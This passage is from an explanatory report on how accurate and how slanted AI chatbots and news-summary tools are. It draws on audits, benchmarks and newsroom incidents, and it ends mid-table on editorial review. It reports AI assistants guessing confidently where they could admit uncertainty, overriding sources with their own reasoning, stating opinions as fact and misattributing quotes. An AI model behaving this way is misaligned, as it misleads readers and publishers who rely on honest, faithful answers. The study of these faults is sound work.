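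These figures are less certain than they look. Experts who checked the same claims agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39), mostly because they differed over how strictly to read phrases such as "most states". The judge also called too many claims false, although Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of its "false" verdicts were right or defensible. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 also got the best score. A model may miss its own errors when it checks itself, so ChatGPT's lead needs confirmation from a different judge. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 came fifth of six.

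Which rate matters depends on who is using the answer. Someone looking up the result of a vote cares whether that one claim is right, but a publisher is responsible for every claim in an answer it puts its name on, so the last column is the relevant one for publishers.

### Why the search step causes so many errors

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify all 1,497 wrong answers by cause, with a majority vote where possible:

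| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| The search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The chatbot had the right information but its answer was malformed | 9.2% |
| The chatbot overrode its source with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| It attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| It misread the right source | 3.3% |
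| It confused times or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| It dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The first two causes, both retrieval failures, make up 71.5% of the errors. Misreading the right source was rare. When Suzgun and colleagues switched web search off for the English questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

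A chatbot that relies on a related source can give an answer that is reasonable but wrong for the question. The BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. English-language maritime reports put the figure at 10% to 12%, perhaps because they cover a different period or use a different definition, and chatbots that found those reports repeated their figure. Such answers are not hallucinations, because their sources support them.

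Substitutions of this kind help to explain the poor results in Hindi. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages, and every model had its lowest score in Hindi. The models could write and reason in Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language outlet when answering Hindi questions. The gap may be smaller for readers in India, because the researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which could have favoured English pages. The BBC's Hindi service also carries more local, transport and education stories, on which the chatbots did poorly in every language.

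Legal restrictions affect what a chatbot's search can find. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 did so in 0.2% and Claude never did. The BBC blocks AI companies from copying its site without permission, so a developer that respects the block has to rely on other outlets for the same facts. Each chatbot drew on its own mix of sources, so people who ask different chatbots the same question may unknowingly get answers based on different journalism. Citing more often did not make a chatbot measurably more accurate. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth.

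The 71.5% figure probably overstates the role of search in ordinary use. Suzgun and colleagues asked for details from particular articles, which a chatbot can hardly supply without finding the story. The broadcasters asked questions such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", where the answer depends more on how the assistant weighs and words what it finds. Also, the three models that classified the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of them.

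### Old facts, poor sources and confident guesses

Outdated information was one of the most common faults in the EBU study but accounts for under 2% of the errors in the table, partly because Suzgun and colleagues stated the date in every question, which indicates that recent sources are needed. They also believe that confusion over dates sometimes caused the search to find the wrong source.

An assistant can give outdated facts because it relies on the model's training data or because its search returns an old page. When the BBC's testers asked Copilot about bird flu, it answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article that was accurate when published in 2006. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants also combine articles from different dates into one account, which is especially misleading when a story is still developing. A publisher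 can't prevent these errors just by limiting the search to its own archive, because the archive also contains superseded death tolls and closing dates.

Even recent sources can be unsuitable. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as if it were reporting. In October 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) described how the Washington Post asked six chatbots for voting guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. The chatbots frequently gave wrong information, often because they cited inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-made. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships to supply their chatbots with reliable election information, but these didn't prevent significant errors.

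Assistants don't always tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, even when both are available. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Copilot cited an article that claimed eight million signatures and was published on a site in a fake news network. In another test, researchers asked a similar question in English, and ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data.

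AI assistants rarely say when they can't establish a fact, as a careful journalist would. In the EBU study they declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. OpenAI researchers quoted by the EBU blame training and testing methods that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right gains by guessing. With a penalty of half a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.2 points on average, so the model would score better by answering "I don't know".

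### When the question contains a mistake

Readers misremember names and mix up events, so an assistant also has to notice when a question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 questions from the American and Canadian news. One question drew on a BBC report that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform, but the altered question credited it to the Heritage Foundation. The chatbots now had six options, including that there was not enough information to answer.

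| Model | Correct answers | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The same four models scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions. GPT-5's 19% is barely above the 17% it would get by guessing. Grok often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake, while Claude often spotted the mistake but still chose a wrong option.

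The multiple-choice format makes the results look worse than they would in conversation. For the question on Project 2025, the most helpful reply would be that the figure is right but comes from a different organisation, and that wasn't one of the options. A reader who saw Claude point out the error would be better informed than the 46% suggests. The format doesn't explain GPT-5's result, because GPT-5 missed the false detail in 64% of cases.

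Chatbots do better with well-known falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026, six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six corrected the false claim about the monastery.

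These results probably differ from those of Suzgun and colleagues because of the material as well as the newer models. NewsGuard had already published research on these false stories, and a search can turn up corrections of a widely shared hoax, but nobody publishes a correction of one reader's mistake about which think tank produced a number. NPR also judged the main point of each answer without checking every sentence.

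NPR's test includes the comparison with ordinary search that the other studies lack. NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by that lenient standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the false stories most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. Still, weak search summaries probably affect more readers than weak chatbots, since many more people see the summaries.

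Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found a similar failure rate for Western chatbots in another NewsGuard audit. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time, compared with 53% for seven Chinese chatbots. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that they repeated the falsehood in half of their answers.

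### Do the errors persist in later audits?

Tests from the second half of 2026 show better performance on some tasks but the same kinds of error. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe an analysis of 151,872 answers from seven AI products about closely contested American elections. The analysis found outdated and inaccurate information about candidates and voting, large differences between products, and significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish. The Washington Post's chatbots failed to identify an address's congressional district 48% of the time.

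Local elections are harder for AI systems than national news because they have fewer good sources. A question about the president has thousands, while one about a county race may have a single official page and several poor copies. The voting guides also required complete lists, so one invented or missing candidate made a guide wrong. Neither result gives an error rate for news in general.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* examined whether chatbots' answers stay the same over time. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics, which included asylum support. However, chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

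An editor who tries a few prompts before approving a tool can miss errors that repeating the same questions over many days would reveal. If a chatbot answers a question correctly nine days out of ten, a one-day test has a 90% chance of finding no error, but someone who asks it every day for ten weeks will get a wrong answer on about seven days.

### When the documents are supplied

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on a fixed set of documents instead of the open web. They collected 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, as a reporter might for an investigation. Half were news articles and most of the rest were legal papers. They asked the tools five questions, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a specific one about testimony in particular court cases.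 Each tool worked with 10, 100 or all 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100.

One of the researchers checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence. Twelve of them, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which retrieves passages from the documents and cites them.

NotebookLM's advantage is plausible but not firmly established. Hallucinations appeared in 2 of its 15 answers, compared with 10 of 25 for the other two tools combined. If all three tools were equally prone to hallucinate, NotebookLM would do at least this well by chance about 7% of the time. We also can't tell how much the citations helped, because the tools used different models and handled the documents differently. Gemini, for instance, processed all 300 at once.

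The tools seldom invented people or numbers, although several hallucinations contained made-up quotations. More often, they added interpretations that the documents did not support, such as that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was "intended for legal practitioners". They also dropped attributions, presenting a senator's opinion at a hearing about the dangers of TikTok as fact. In one of the most serious cases, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document never suggested.

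A reporter who checks only names, dates and figures would miss most of these errors. Hagar and colleagues recommend also asking who made each claim, and whether the document argues the point or merely mentions the subject. These checks take longer because a reporter can catch a wrong date by checking one passage, but may have to read the whole document to confirm that nothing in it supports an interpretation.

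AI systems also drop attributions when they answer from web sources. In the EBU study, Copilot presented a Czech politician's praise for NATO's security guarantees as fact. Copilot had found and cited the interview, so better search would not have prevented the error.

Hagar and colleagues don't claim to have measured precise error rates, since they had only 40 answers on one subject, from tools available in summer 2025. The tools also had to reconcile 300 documents, which is harder than most newsroom tasks, such as summarizing a single article in three bullet points.

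### Measuring the faithfulness of a summary

Recent error rates for summaries of single news articles are hard to find, although this is the task publishers most often automate. Researchers usually study it with faithfulness benchmarks, which are collections of articles and summaries labeled to show what the article supports. Some benchmarks measure how often a model's summaries contain errors, while others test whether software can detect errors in existing summaries.

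Older scoring methods count the words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person, which is a poor guide to faithfulness. If the reference is "The council voted seven to five to close the library," a method that only counts shared words would give a perfect score to a summary that reads "The council voted five to seven to close the library," although it reverses the result.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) reviews benchmarks that look for such errors directly. One, FRANK, sorts errors by whether they concern who or what the sentence is about, what happened, the circumstances, or the links between sentences. Another, SummEdits, pairs accurate summaries with versions that differ by only a few words. These changes are hard to detect because the altered summary still reads well and stays close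 to the article's meaning.

As models have become more capable, subtle errors have become a greater concern than crude ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists changed quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order among the distortions that language models still introduce. In the library story, for example, a summary might say "Visitor numbers fell after the council cut opening hours" when the article says that the council cut the hours because fewer people came. Every name and number would be correct, but the blame would shift from the public to the council. In medical summarization, Williams (2026) found in *Faithful by Design* that unsupported claims were the main fault in 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

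A good benchmark score may not carry over to a particular newsroom. Existing benchmarks consist mostly of English-language news and dialogue, so they are of little use to a publisher in Danish or Hindi. A model can also score higher on old articles than it would on new ones if it was trained on the old articles or on other coverage of the same events.

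## Do AI summaries slant the news or leave out viewpoints?

A summary can take every detail from its source and still be unfair. Suppose a local paper publishes this report:

> The council voted seven to five on Tuesday to close the town library. The finance officer estimates that this will save £180,000 a year, and Councillor Dale said the branch "has had its day". The librarian said 400 people a week use its computers, many of them to apply for benefits. The chair cut public questions from an hour to ten minutes, and protesters then shouted from the gallery.

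An AI tool summarises it like this:

> The council voted on Tuesday to close a library that has had its day, and the finance officer estimates a saving of £180,000 a year. Protesters heckled from the gallery, and the chair cut public questions to ten minutes.

A fact-checker would find a basis in the report for every part of this summary, but it favours closure in four ways:

| Fault | In the example | How to check for it |
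|---|---|---|
| Omission | The librarian's argument has gone, while both arguments for closure remain | List each position in the article and who holds it, then tick those that the summary keeps. It is a fault if one side loses all its arguments |
| Opinion stated as fact | "Has had its day" no longer has a speaker | For each judgement or estimate in the summary, find its holder in the article and look for that name in the summary |
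| Loaded wording | "Heckled" replaces "shouted" | Put the article's own word back. It is a fault if a judgement disappears |
| Altered order | The protest now seems to have caused the cut in public questions | Compare the sequence of events, and what comes first, with the article |

Loaded wording is a form of editorialisation. Researchers use the broader term "framing" for any emphasis, omission or wording that makes one interpretation of an event stand out.

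### Opinions and judgements in assistants' answers

Journalists in the EBU study found significant problems with telling opinion from fact in 6% of AI assistants' answers, and at least minor ones in 24%. They also checked for editorialisation in the 2,221 answers that used, or claimed to use, their own organisation's reporting, and found significant cases in 6% and at least minor ones in 20%. Gemini had significant cases in 11% of its answers, and ChatGPT and Copilot in under 4%.

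AI answers to a question about how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs were slanted in both directions. Copilot's answer for Radio-Canada stated as fact that the tariffs were equivalent to those of America's trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, and several economists had refuted it. ChatGPT's answer for the Belgian broadcaster RTBF called Trump's methods "simplistic, even flawed" and credited RTBF, which had used neither word.

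Assistants can also wrongly present a broadcaster as taking a side in a dispute it reports on. Gemini listed Sweden's SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, although SVT as an organisation had not criticised him. Such errors are especially damaging for public service media.

The rates varied widely between broadcasters, from 1% to 17% for significant cases of opinion presented as fact. Assistants may do worse in some languages, but journalists may also have applied different standards, and each set of ratings covered only about 120 answers.

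### What happens to an article's slant

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested summaries of single articles. They collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In early 2026, they had the built-in AI tools of three web browsers summarise each article. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then rated the political slant of every article and summary.

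About 31% of the slanted articles got a less slanted summary, while only 5% of the neutral articles got a slanted one. But most of the articles were neutral to begin with, so even a small percentage of them offsets part of the improvement. The overall shares give a better picture of how much each browser changed:

| Text | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 21% | 61% | 18% |
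| Perplexity Comet summaries | 19% | 63% | 18% |
| Google Chrome summaries | 17% | 68% | 15% |
| Microsoft Edge summaries | 16% | 75% | 9% |

Comet hardly changed the mix of political slants. Edge changed it most, halving the share of right-leaning texts but cutting the left-leaning share by only a quarter. GPT-5.2's ratings of slant matched human ratings 80% of the time in a small check, so differences of a point or two mean little.

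All three browsers also toned down praise of Republicans (41% of such articles) more often than criticism of them (23%). For Democrats, the figures were almost equal (35% and 33%). After reading 20 of the articles, Xia and colleagues suggest that much of this difference comes from the articles rather than the browsers. Praise often depends on framing and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses, while criticism of Republicans tended to be the whole point of an article. Criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans.

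That doesn't fully account for Edge, which introduced its summaries as "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones.

Summaries that are balanced overall can still be slanted on particular subjects. The tools gave left-leaning summaries to 14% of neutral articles about gender and diversity, and right-leaning summaries to 3%. On Israel and the Middle East, they neutralised 45% of left-leaning articles but only 33% of right-leaning ones. A publisher testing its own tool should therefore check contested subjects separately.

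Summaries usually reduced anger, but 12% of the articles that expressed no fear got a summary that did. This mostly happened because the summary condensed a criticism or threat and dropped the hedges around it. One article opened with the news that a fire was under control and then described how it had started. The summaries began with the fire breaking out, which kept the events in chronological order but lost the journalist's opening reassurance.

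This recent study also checked summaries of single articles. On average, the article fully supported 83% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. A human annotator found 163 faulty sentences in a sample of 880. Only nine of these were entirely invented, and 51 had attribution errors, often because the summary credited two speakers jointly with everything either had said.

Models look worse in *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025), which compared them with journalists. The researchers had three OpenAI models vote on whether one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems framed the event, then used expert labels for 320 summaries to correct for errors in the votes. The human-written summaries framed political news about 53% of the time and health and science news 31% of the time. Many of the larger models exceeded both rates. For example, one human summary reports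 a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. For the same article, one system wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal".

The human rates suggest that framing isn't always unfair. Pastorino and Moosavi also labelled only the summaries, so a model may sometimes have carried over a frame from the article. The systems they tested, including GPT-4, are several generations old, so the browser study is a better guide to current products.

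### When one summary covers several articles

An answer about a news event often draws on several articles, so the model also selects whose account to include. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, estimated how much of a summary came from each group in the source material, such as supporters of each party. A summary has "ratio fairness" if the groups' shares match those in the source, and "equal fairness" if every group gets the same share.

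In one study, a summary counted as unfair if any group's share of it was less than 80% of that group's share of the source. For example, if 30% of the source material about a library opposes closing it, at least 24% of the summary must do so too. By this test, 74% of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, and summaries written by people often failed as well. The study used tweets, reviews, debates and court hearings, not news articles.

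In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) measured how many viewpoints AI summaries of news include. They collected 245 stories with ten articles each and looked for questions that the articles answered differently, such as why a council had closed a library. People then checked how many of these answers a model's summary included. GPT-4 covered 37%, or about three of the eight or nine answers for a typical story, although 96% of its sentences were faithful to the articles. No short summary could include every answer, so 100% isn't a sensible target. Models tended to rely on the first and last articles they received and overlook those in the middle.

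*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 openly available models on 181 events that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets had all covered. A classifier labelled the political leaning of the summaries. Even when each group of outlets supplied the same number of articles, centrist content made up 4% to 22% of the summaries. Right-leaning content had the largest share in the summaries from ten of the 13 models.

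On the full set of events, the gap between the most and least represented leanings averaged 48 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. Some gap is unavoidable, since labelling 12 sentences at random would produce a gap of about 28 points.

These results seem to contradict the browser study, in which summaries moved towards the centre. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) also found a drift towards the centre in nine models prompted to write faithful, centrist, left-wing and right-wing summaries. The tasks differ, because a model that combines several articles can choose between them. The measures also differ. The classifier used by Huang, Maab and Yamagishi was trained on news articles to separate left, centre and right, and a plain factual sentence may not resemble the "centre" articles. The dataset has no human-written summaries, so it is unclear whether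 a good editor would have come closer to a third for each leaning.

### Which outlets an assistant chooses

Some viewpoints disappear before the model writes anything, because its search returns only certain outlets. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) had three models and Google News search for the latest news on 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise, every day for a week in May 2025. They asked each model for ten articles and compared the sources using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets.

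| System | Different outlets per topic | Political leaning, compared with Google News | Factual reliability, compared with Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 19.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 | Slightly further left | No clear difference |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 | Further right | Slightly lower |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 11.1 | Further right | Higher |

Gemini's results came from fewer outlets, but this could be due to chance. Only GPT-4o-Mini concentrated its results on a few outlets significantly more than Google News did. The reliability results depend on whose ratings are used. When Minici and colleagues used Wikipedia's list of reliable sources instead, all three models scored higher than Google News.

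The New York Times and the Guardian were less prominent in the models' results than in Google News. Claude often chose official and advocacy sources, such as the White House and the American Civil Liberties Union. These sources give readers the original statement without the questions a reporter would have raised about it.

GPT-4o-Mini ranked OpenAI's media partners higher and gave them more of the available places than the other systems did. One possible explanation is commercial favouritism. Another is that partners let OpenAI use their articles, while many other publishers block it.

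Describing the reader as young or old, rich or poor, male or female, or left- or right-wing made no significant difference to the results. This is some evidence against a filter bubble in the choice of outlets.

Other audits disagree about the direction of the slant. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) cites earlier research in which AI search tools leaned left and returned more low-credibility sources than Google News. The balance probably depends on the product, the date and which publishers allow access. In Britain, *Revealed*, by the think tank IPPR, found no BBC journalism in answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, while the Telegraph appeared in 4% of ChatGPT's answers.

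The number of outlets an assistant draws on only roughly indicates the range of viewpoints, since ten newspapers may print the same agency report. But if the assistant never retrieves the local paper, it can't include what a local librarian told only that paper's reporter.

### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to ask for fairness in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues added their definition of fairness to GPT-3.5's instructions, the share of unfair summaries fell from 51.1% to 47.5%, a reduction of about one unfair summary in 14.

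Huang, Maab and Yamagishi tried four prompts on newer models. The most consistent prompt told the models step by step to identify the different viewpoints, represent them in proportion and add no opinions. None of the prompts made much difference to whether a summary treated people and organisations as favourably or unfavourably as the articles had. Even without prompts to be fair, all three model families mentioned only 7% to 10% of the people, organisations and places in the articles. With those prompts they mentioned even fewer, so a summary can look more balanced while leaving out more of the people involved.

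Another approach is to select passages before writing the summary. Huang, Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the five most important sentences of each article and gave GPT-3.5 the full articles. Coverage was almost the same, at 37% and 36%. Because the models differed, the comparison doesn't show what effect selection had. Models that worked from selected sentences were relatively good at including rare answers. But if "important" means what most articles mention, selection could remove a minority view.

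A system can also write several summaries and choose the fairest. In the 2026 study, the largest model in each family compared the family's summaries and picked one. This made Llama's summaries more equal, left Qwen's almost unchanged and made Gemma's worse on most measures. None of these methods guarantees balance the way a quota does in a news recommender.

Fine-tuning had a clearer effect on framing. In the study by Pastorino and Moosavi, systems trained on the BBC's human-written summaries had framing rates roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same systems without that training. Fine-tuning would suit a publisher with a large archive of summaries it considers fair, but any slant in the archive would pass to the model.

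### Neutrality for a publisher with a political line

Many newspapers openly support a political position, and a summary that moves their articles to the centre misrepresents them. Suppose the local paper campaigns to save the library and publishes an editorial that calls the closure "an act of neglect". There are three ways to summarise it:

- "The article discusses the effects of the closure" is neutral, but conceals what the paper argued.
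- "The closure is an act of neglect" keeps the argument but presents it as fact.
- "The paper argues that the closure is an act of neglect" keeps the argument and tells readers whose it is.

The third version is best for both a publisher's own tool and a platform. Edge's wording was sometimes closer to the first version, though it didn't completely hide the argument. Comet summarized one article only as arguing that it is misleading to blame Trump for something, while Edge summarized it as discussing whether Trump was responsible and arguing that a critic oversimplified key facts.

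Neutrality should therefore mean that the summary adds no position of its own and attributes the positions it reports. To test this, a publisher can rate the article and the summary on the same political scale and compare the scores, instead of expecting every summary to score zero. By that standard, some of the reductions in slant that Xia and colleagues count as improvements are errors, especially in summaries of opinion pieces. They acknowledge that framing and tone can convey an event's importance and reveal a journalist's perspective. If a summary removes these signs, a partisan outlet may look more impartial than it is.

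On the other hand, calmer summaries might reduce hostility between parties or bring back people who avoid the news because it upsets them. Xia and colleagues did not test how readers react. A browser could offer toned-down summaries if it labelled them as such.

A publisher with a political line can't assume that a prompt will preserve it. Kennedy and colleagues found a drift towards the centre even under left-wing and right-wing prompts, though Grok 4 followed such prompts much more strongly than the other models. But a political line doesn't excuse the faults in the library summary. A campaigning paper may cover the closure every day and attack it in editorials, but if its news report quotes the finance officer's estimate, the summary shouldn't leave out the case for closure.

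### When equal space misleads

Equal fairness, like quotas in a news recommender, works badly for questions of fact, such as whether American tariffs matched those of other countries. A summary that gave one sentence each to the White House and the economists would attribute both claims correctly, but readers might conclude that nobody can know. The summary should state what the figures show and then report who disputes them.

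Ratio fairness has a different weakness, because it treats the amount of coverage as a measure of importance. If eight of ten outlets reprint the council's press release, a proportional summary would give the council 80% of the space. The summariser should count those eight articles as one source.

Short summaries can't follow either rule exactly. If a view takes up 20% of an article, giving it one sentence of a three-sentence summary is too much and leaving it out is too little, so a clause is usually better. In a dispute about values, a workable rule is to include each main position with its holder and its best argument, even if one gets fewer words. The library summary could do this by adding that, according to the librarian, 400 people a week use the computers.

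## How can a publisher catch errors before readers see them?

A publisher that summarises its own articles can check each summary against the original text. It can automate this check for every summary and have its editors review only the doubtful ones.

### Keeping the model to its source

Before the model writes anything, the software should check that the prompt contains the current version of the right article, and the prompt should tell the model to leave out whatever the article doesn't support. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mistakes for the trade site Press Gazette, gives two examples from Danish newspapers of what can happen otherwise. A journalist at Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotes from an earlier article, but the tool never received that article and made up the results. Berlingske had to remove seven paragraphs. At Politiken, staff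 had a tool that builds fact boxes from the paper's archive, but somebody used an open AI tool instead. Nobody checked the result, and the paper printed false claims about an author's books and prizes.

A restricted model must also be allowed to give no answer. In July 2024 the Washington Post launched Climate Answers, a chatbot that draws only on the paper's climate reporting and cites it. Vineet Khosla, the Post's chief technology officer, said in Nieman Lab's *Why “Sorry, I don’t know” is sometimes the best answer* (2024) that Google might see a non-answer as a failure, "but for us, that is success".

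### Testing each claim

A model can still add unsupported material when summarizing an article it has been given, so the next step is to split the summary into claims that software can check one at a time. For example, the sentence "The council voted seven to five on Tuesday to close the library, which will save £180,000 a year" contains four claims. They are that the council voted for closure, that the vote was seven to five, that it happened on Tuesday, and that closure will save £180,000 a year. The article supports the first three but gives the saving only as the finance officer's estimate, so the last claim should fail the check. A single score for the whole sentence could miss this error because the other three claims are correct.

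Software can test a claim against the article in several ways:

- An entailment model is a fairly small model that has learned from pairs of texts whether one supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. It is cheap enough to run on every output, but it can miss support that is spread over several paragraphs.
- A question-answering check turns the claim into a question, such as "How many councillors voted for closure?", and answers it once from the summary and once from the article. Different answers point to an error. This works well for names and numbers but poorly for tone.
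- An LLM judge reads the claim, the article and a set of written instructions, then gives a verdict with reasons. It can apply an editorial rule, such as the one on attributing estimates. It costs more, and it may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the summary, so the two should come from different developers.

None of these methods catches omissions, so the publisher still has to compare the summary with a list of the positions in the article.

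### How well does automatic correction work?

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, August 2026) describes a system that checks summaries using several sources and two judge models. One model, Qwen-Plus, extracts up to ten claims from a summary. For each claim, the system collects the first 2,000 characters of the article, the openings of three Wikipedia articles and five web search results. Two models from different developers, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, then score how far this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average score is above 0.5, Qwen-Plus rewrites only the faulty words, and the process repeats up to three times.

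The summary gets the score of its worst claim. If three claims score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the summary scores 0.8, which triggers a correction, whereas the average of 0.33 would pass.

Xie and Ni tested the system on 100 news summaries, 43 of them faithful and 57 with a small planted error. It left the faithful summaries alone, which matters because a checker that damages good text is worse than none. But it corrected very little. The average factuality score rose from 81 to 82 out of 100 overall, and from 67 to 69 for the faulty summaries. Faithful summaries scored 99, so the two-point rise is equivalent to fully correcting about four of the 57 faulty ones. The system made no edits when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen-Plus.

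Three human raters found a larger improvement in a sample of 50 summaries, with average factual reliability rising from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. This is hard to reconcile with the automatic scores, which suggest that the system fixed about 4% of summaries. A correction can raise a rating by at most four points, so an average rise of 0.36 requires changes to at least 9% of the summaries.

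A publisher would also need a stricter test that requires sources to support each claim, because the system only looks for contradictions. An unsupported remark about falling visitor numbers at the library could pass because no source contradicts it. Wikipedia and web searches may help with older facts, but they may offer nothing or an outdated account for a story the paper has just broken. Judge models stronger than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, would probably catch more errors. Each summary took about a minute, which would still be too slow for some uses.

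### Checking quotations

Software can check direct quotations without a judge by searching the article for the words between quotation marks, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation style. If the article says "has had its day," a summary that quotes it as "had its day long ago" would fail, even though the meaning is close. The software should block any summary that fails this check.

Comparing quotations with their sources would also have helped at the New York Times, which printed an AI tool's summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as a quotation from him. The Times corrected the error more than two weeks later. The technology site Ars Technica fired a reporter who had published ChatGPT's paraphrases of a blog post as the blogger's own words. Tobitt reports that neither reporter had checked the quotations against the original.

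Checking that a quote exactly matches the source text doesn't confirm who said it. If a summary attributes a councillor's words to a librarian, the quote will still match, so an LLM judge or an editor has to check the name. Exact matching also misses false paraphrases. Ars Technica now bars its reporters from using AI to extract or summarise anything they will attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase.

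### Review, correction and logging

Editors can also miss errors. At the technology site CNET, editors outlined 77 financial explainers, had an AI tool draft them, and edited the drafts, but later had to correct 41 of them. The newspaper chain McClatchy uses an AI tool to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences. One version, in the Sacramento Bee, mixed up different women's experiences in a story about sexual assault allegations against a politician. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the story had gone through the review that company policy requires.

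Reviewers would find more errors if the software showed them each claim beside the passage that is supposed to support it. When a summary reads fluently, they have little reason to stop at an incorrect sentence. But nobody knows how much this would help. In *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism*, a research review for CNTI, Dungee (2026) found that researchers have paid little attention to how news organisations should evaluate AI tools, and that existing work ignores the business side. In an accompanying note, CNTI's director, Amy Mitchell, lists the effectiveness of human review and correction among the questions that need new research. She also argues that no single set of measures suits every use, and that publishers need to know how to adjust their tests when a supplier updates its model.

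*Domain-Specific Evaluation Strategies for AI in Journalism* (2024) recommends studying how people work with a tool as well as what the tool produces. A publisher could do this by adding 20 summaries with known errors to the review queue each month and counting how many the editors catch. If they catch 12, the publisher knows that errors can often get through even when an editor checks every summary.

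Some errors will still reach readers, so the software should log every output with the article version, prompt, model, check results and reviewer's decision. If the paper later corrects the £180,000 saving to £108,000, the log shows which summaries contain the old figure. Bloomberg launched AI summaries in January 2025, and by the end of March The Washington Times (2025) had found at least 20 that Bloomberg had removed after publication. Bloomberg said its experts evaluate the summaries to refine the model, which improves future summaries but doesn't help people who have already read a wrong one.

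### Why personalisation breaks review before publication

Suppose 5% of a model's outputs contain an error, and an automatic checker catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the good outputs. Also suppose that editors review everything it flags and fix every error they see.

| What the publisher produces each day | Outputs | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs flagged | Reviews | Errors missed |
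|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summary for each of 200 stories | 200 | 8 | 19 | 27 | 2 |
| Six fixed versions of each story | 1,200 | 48 | 114 | 162 | 12 |
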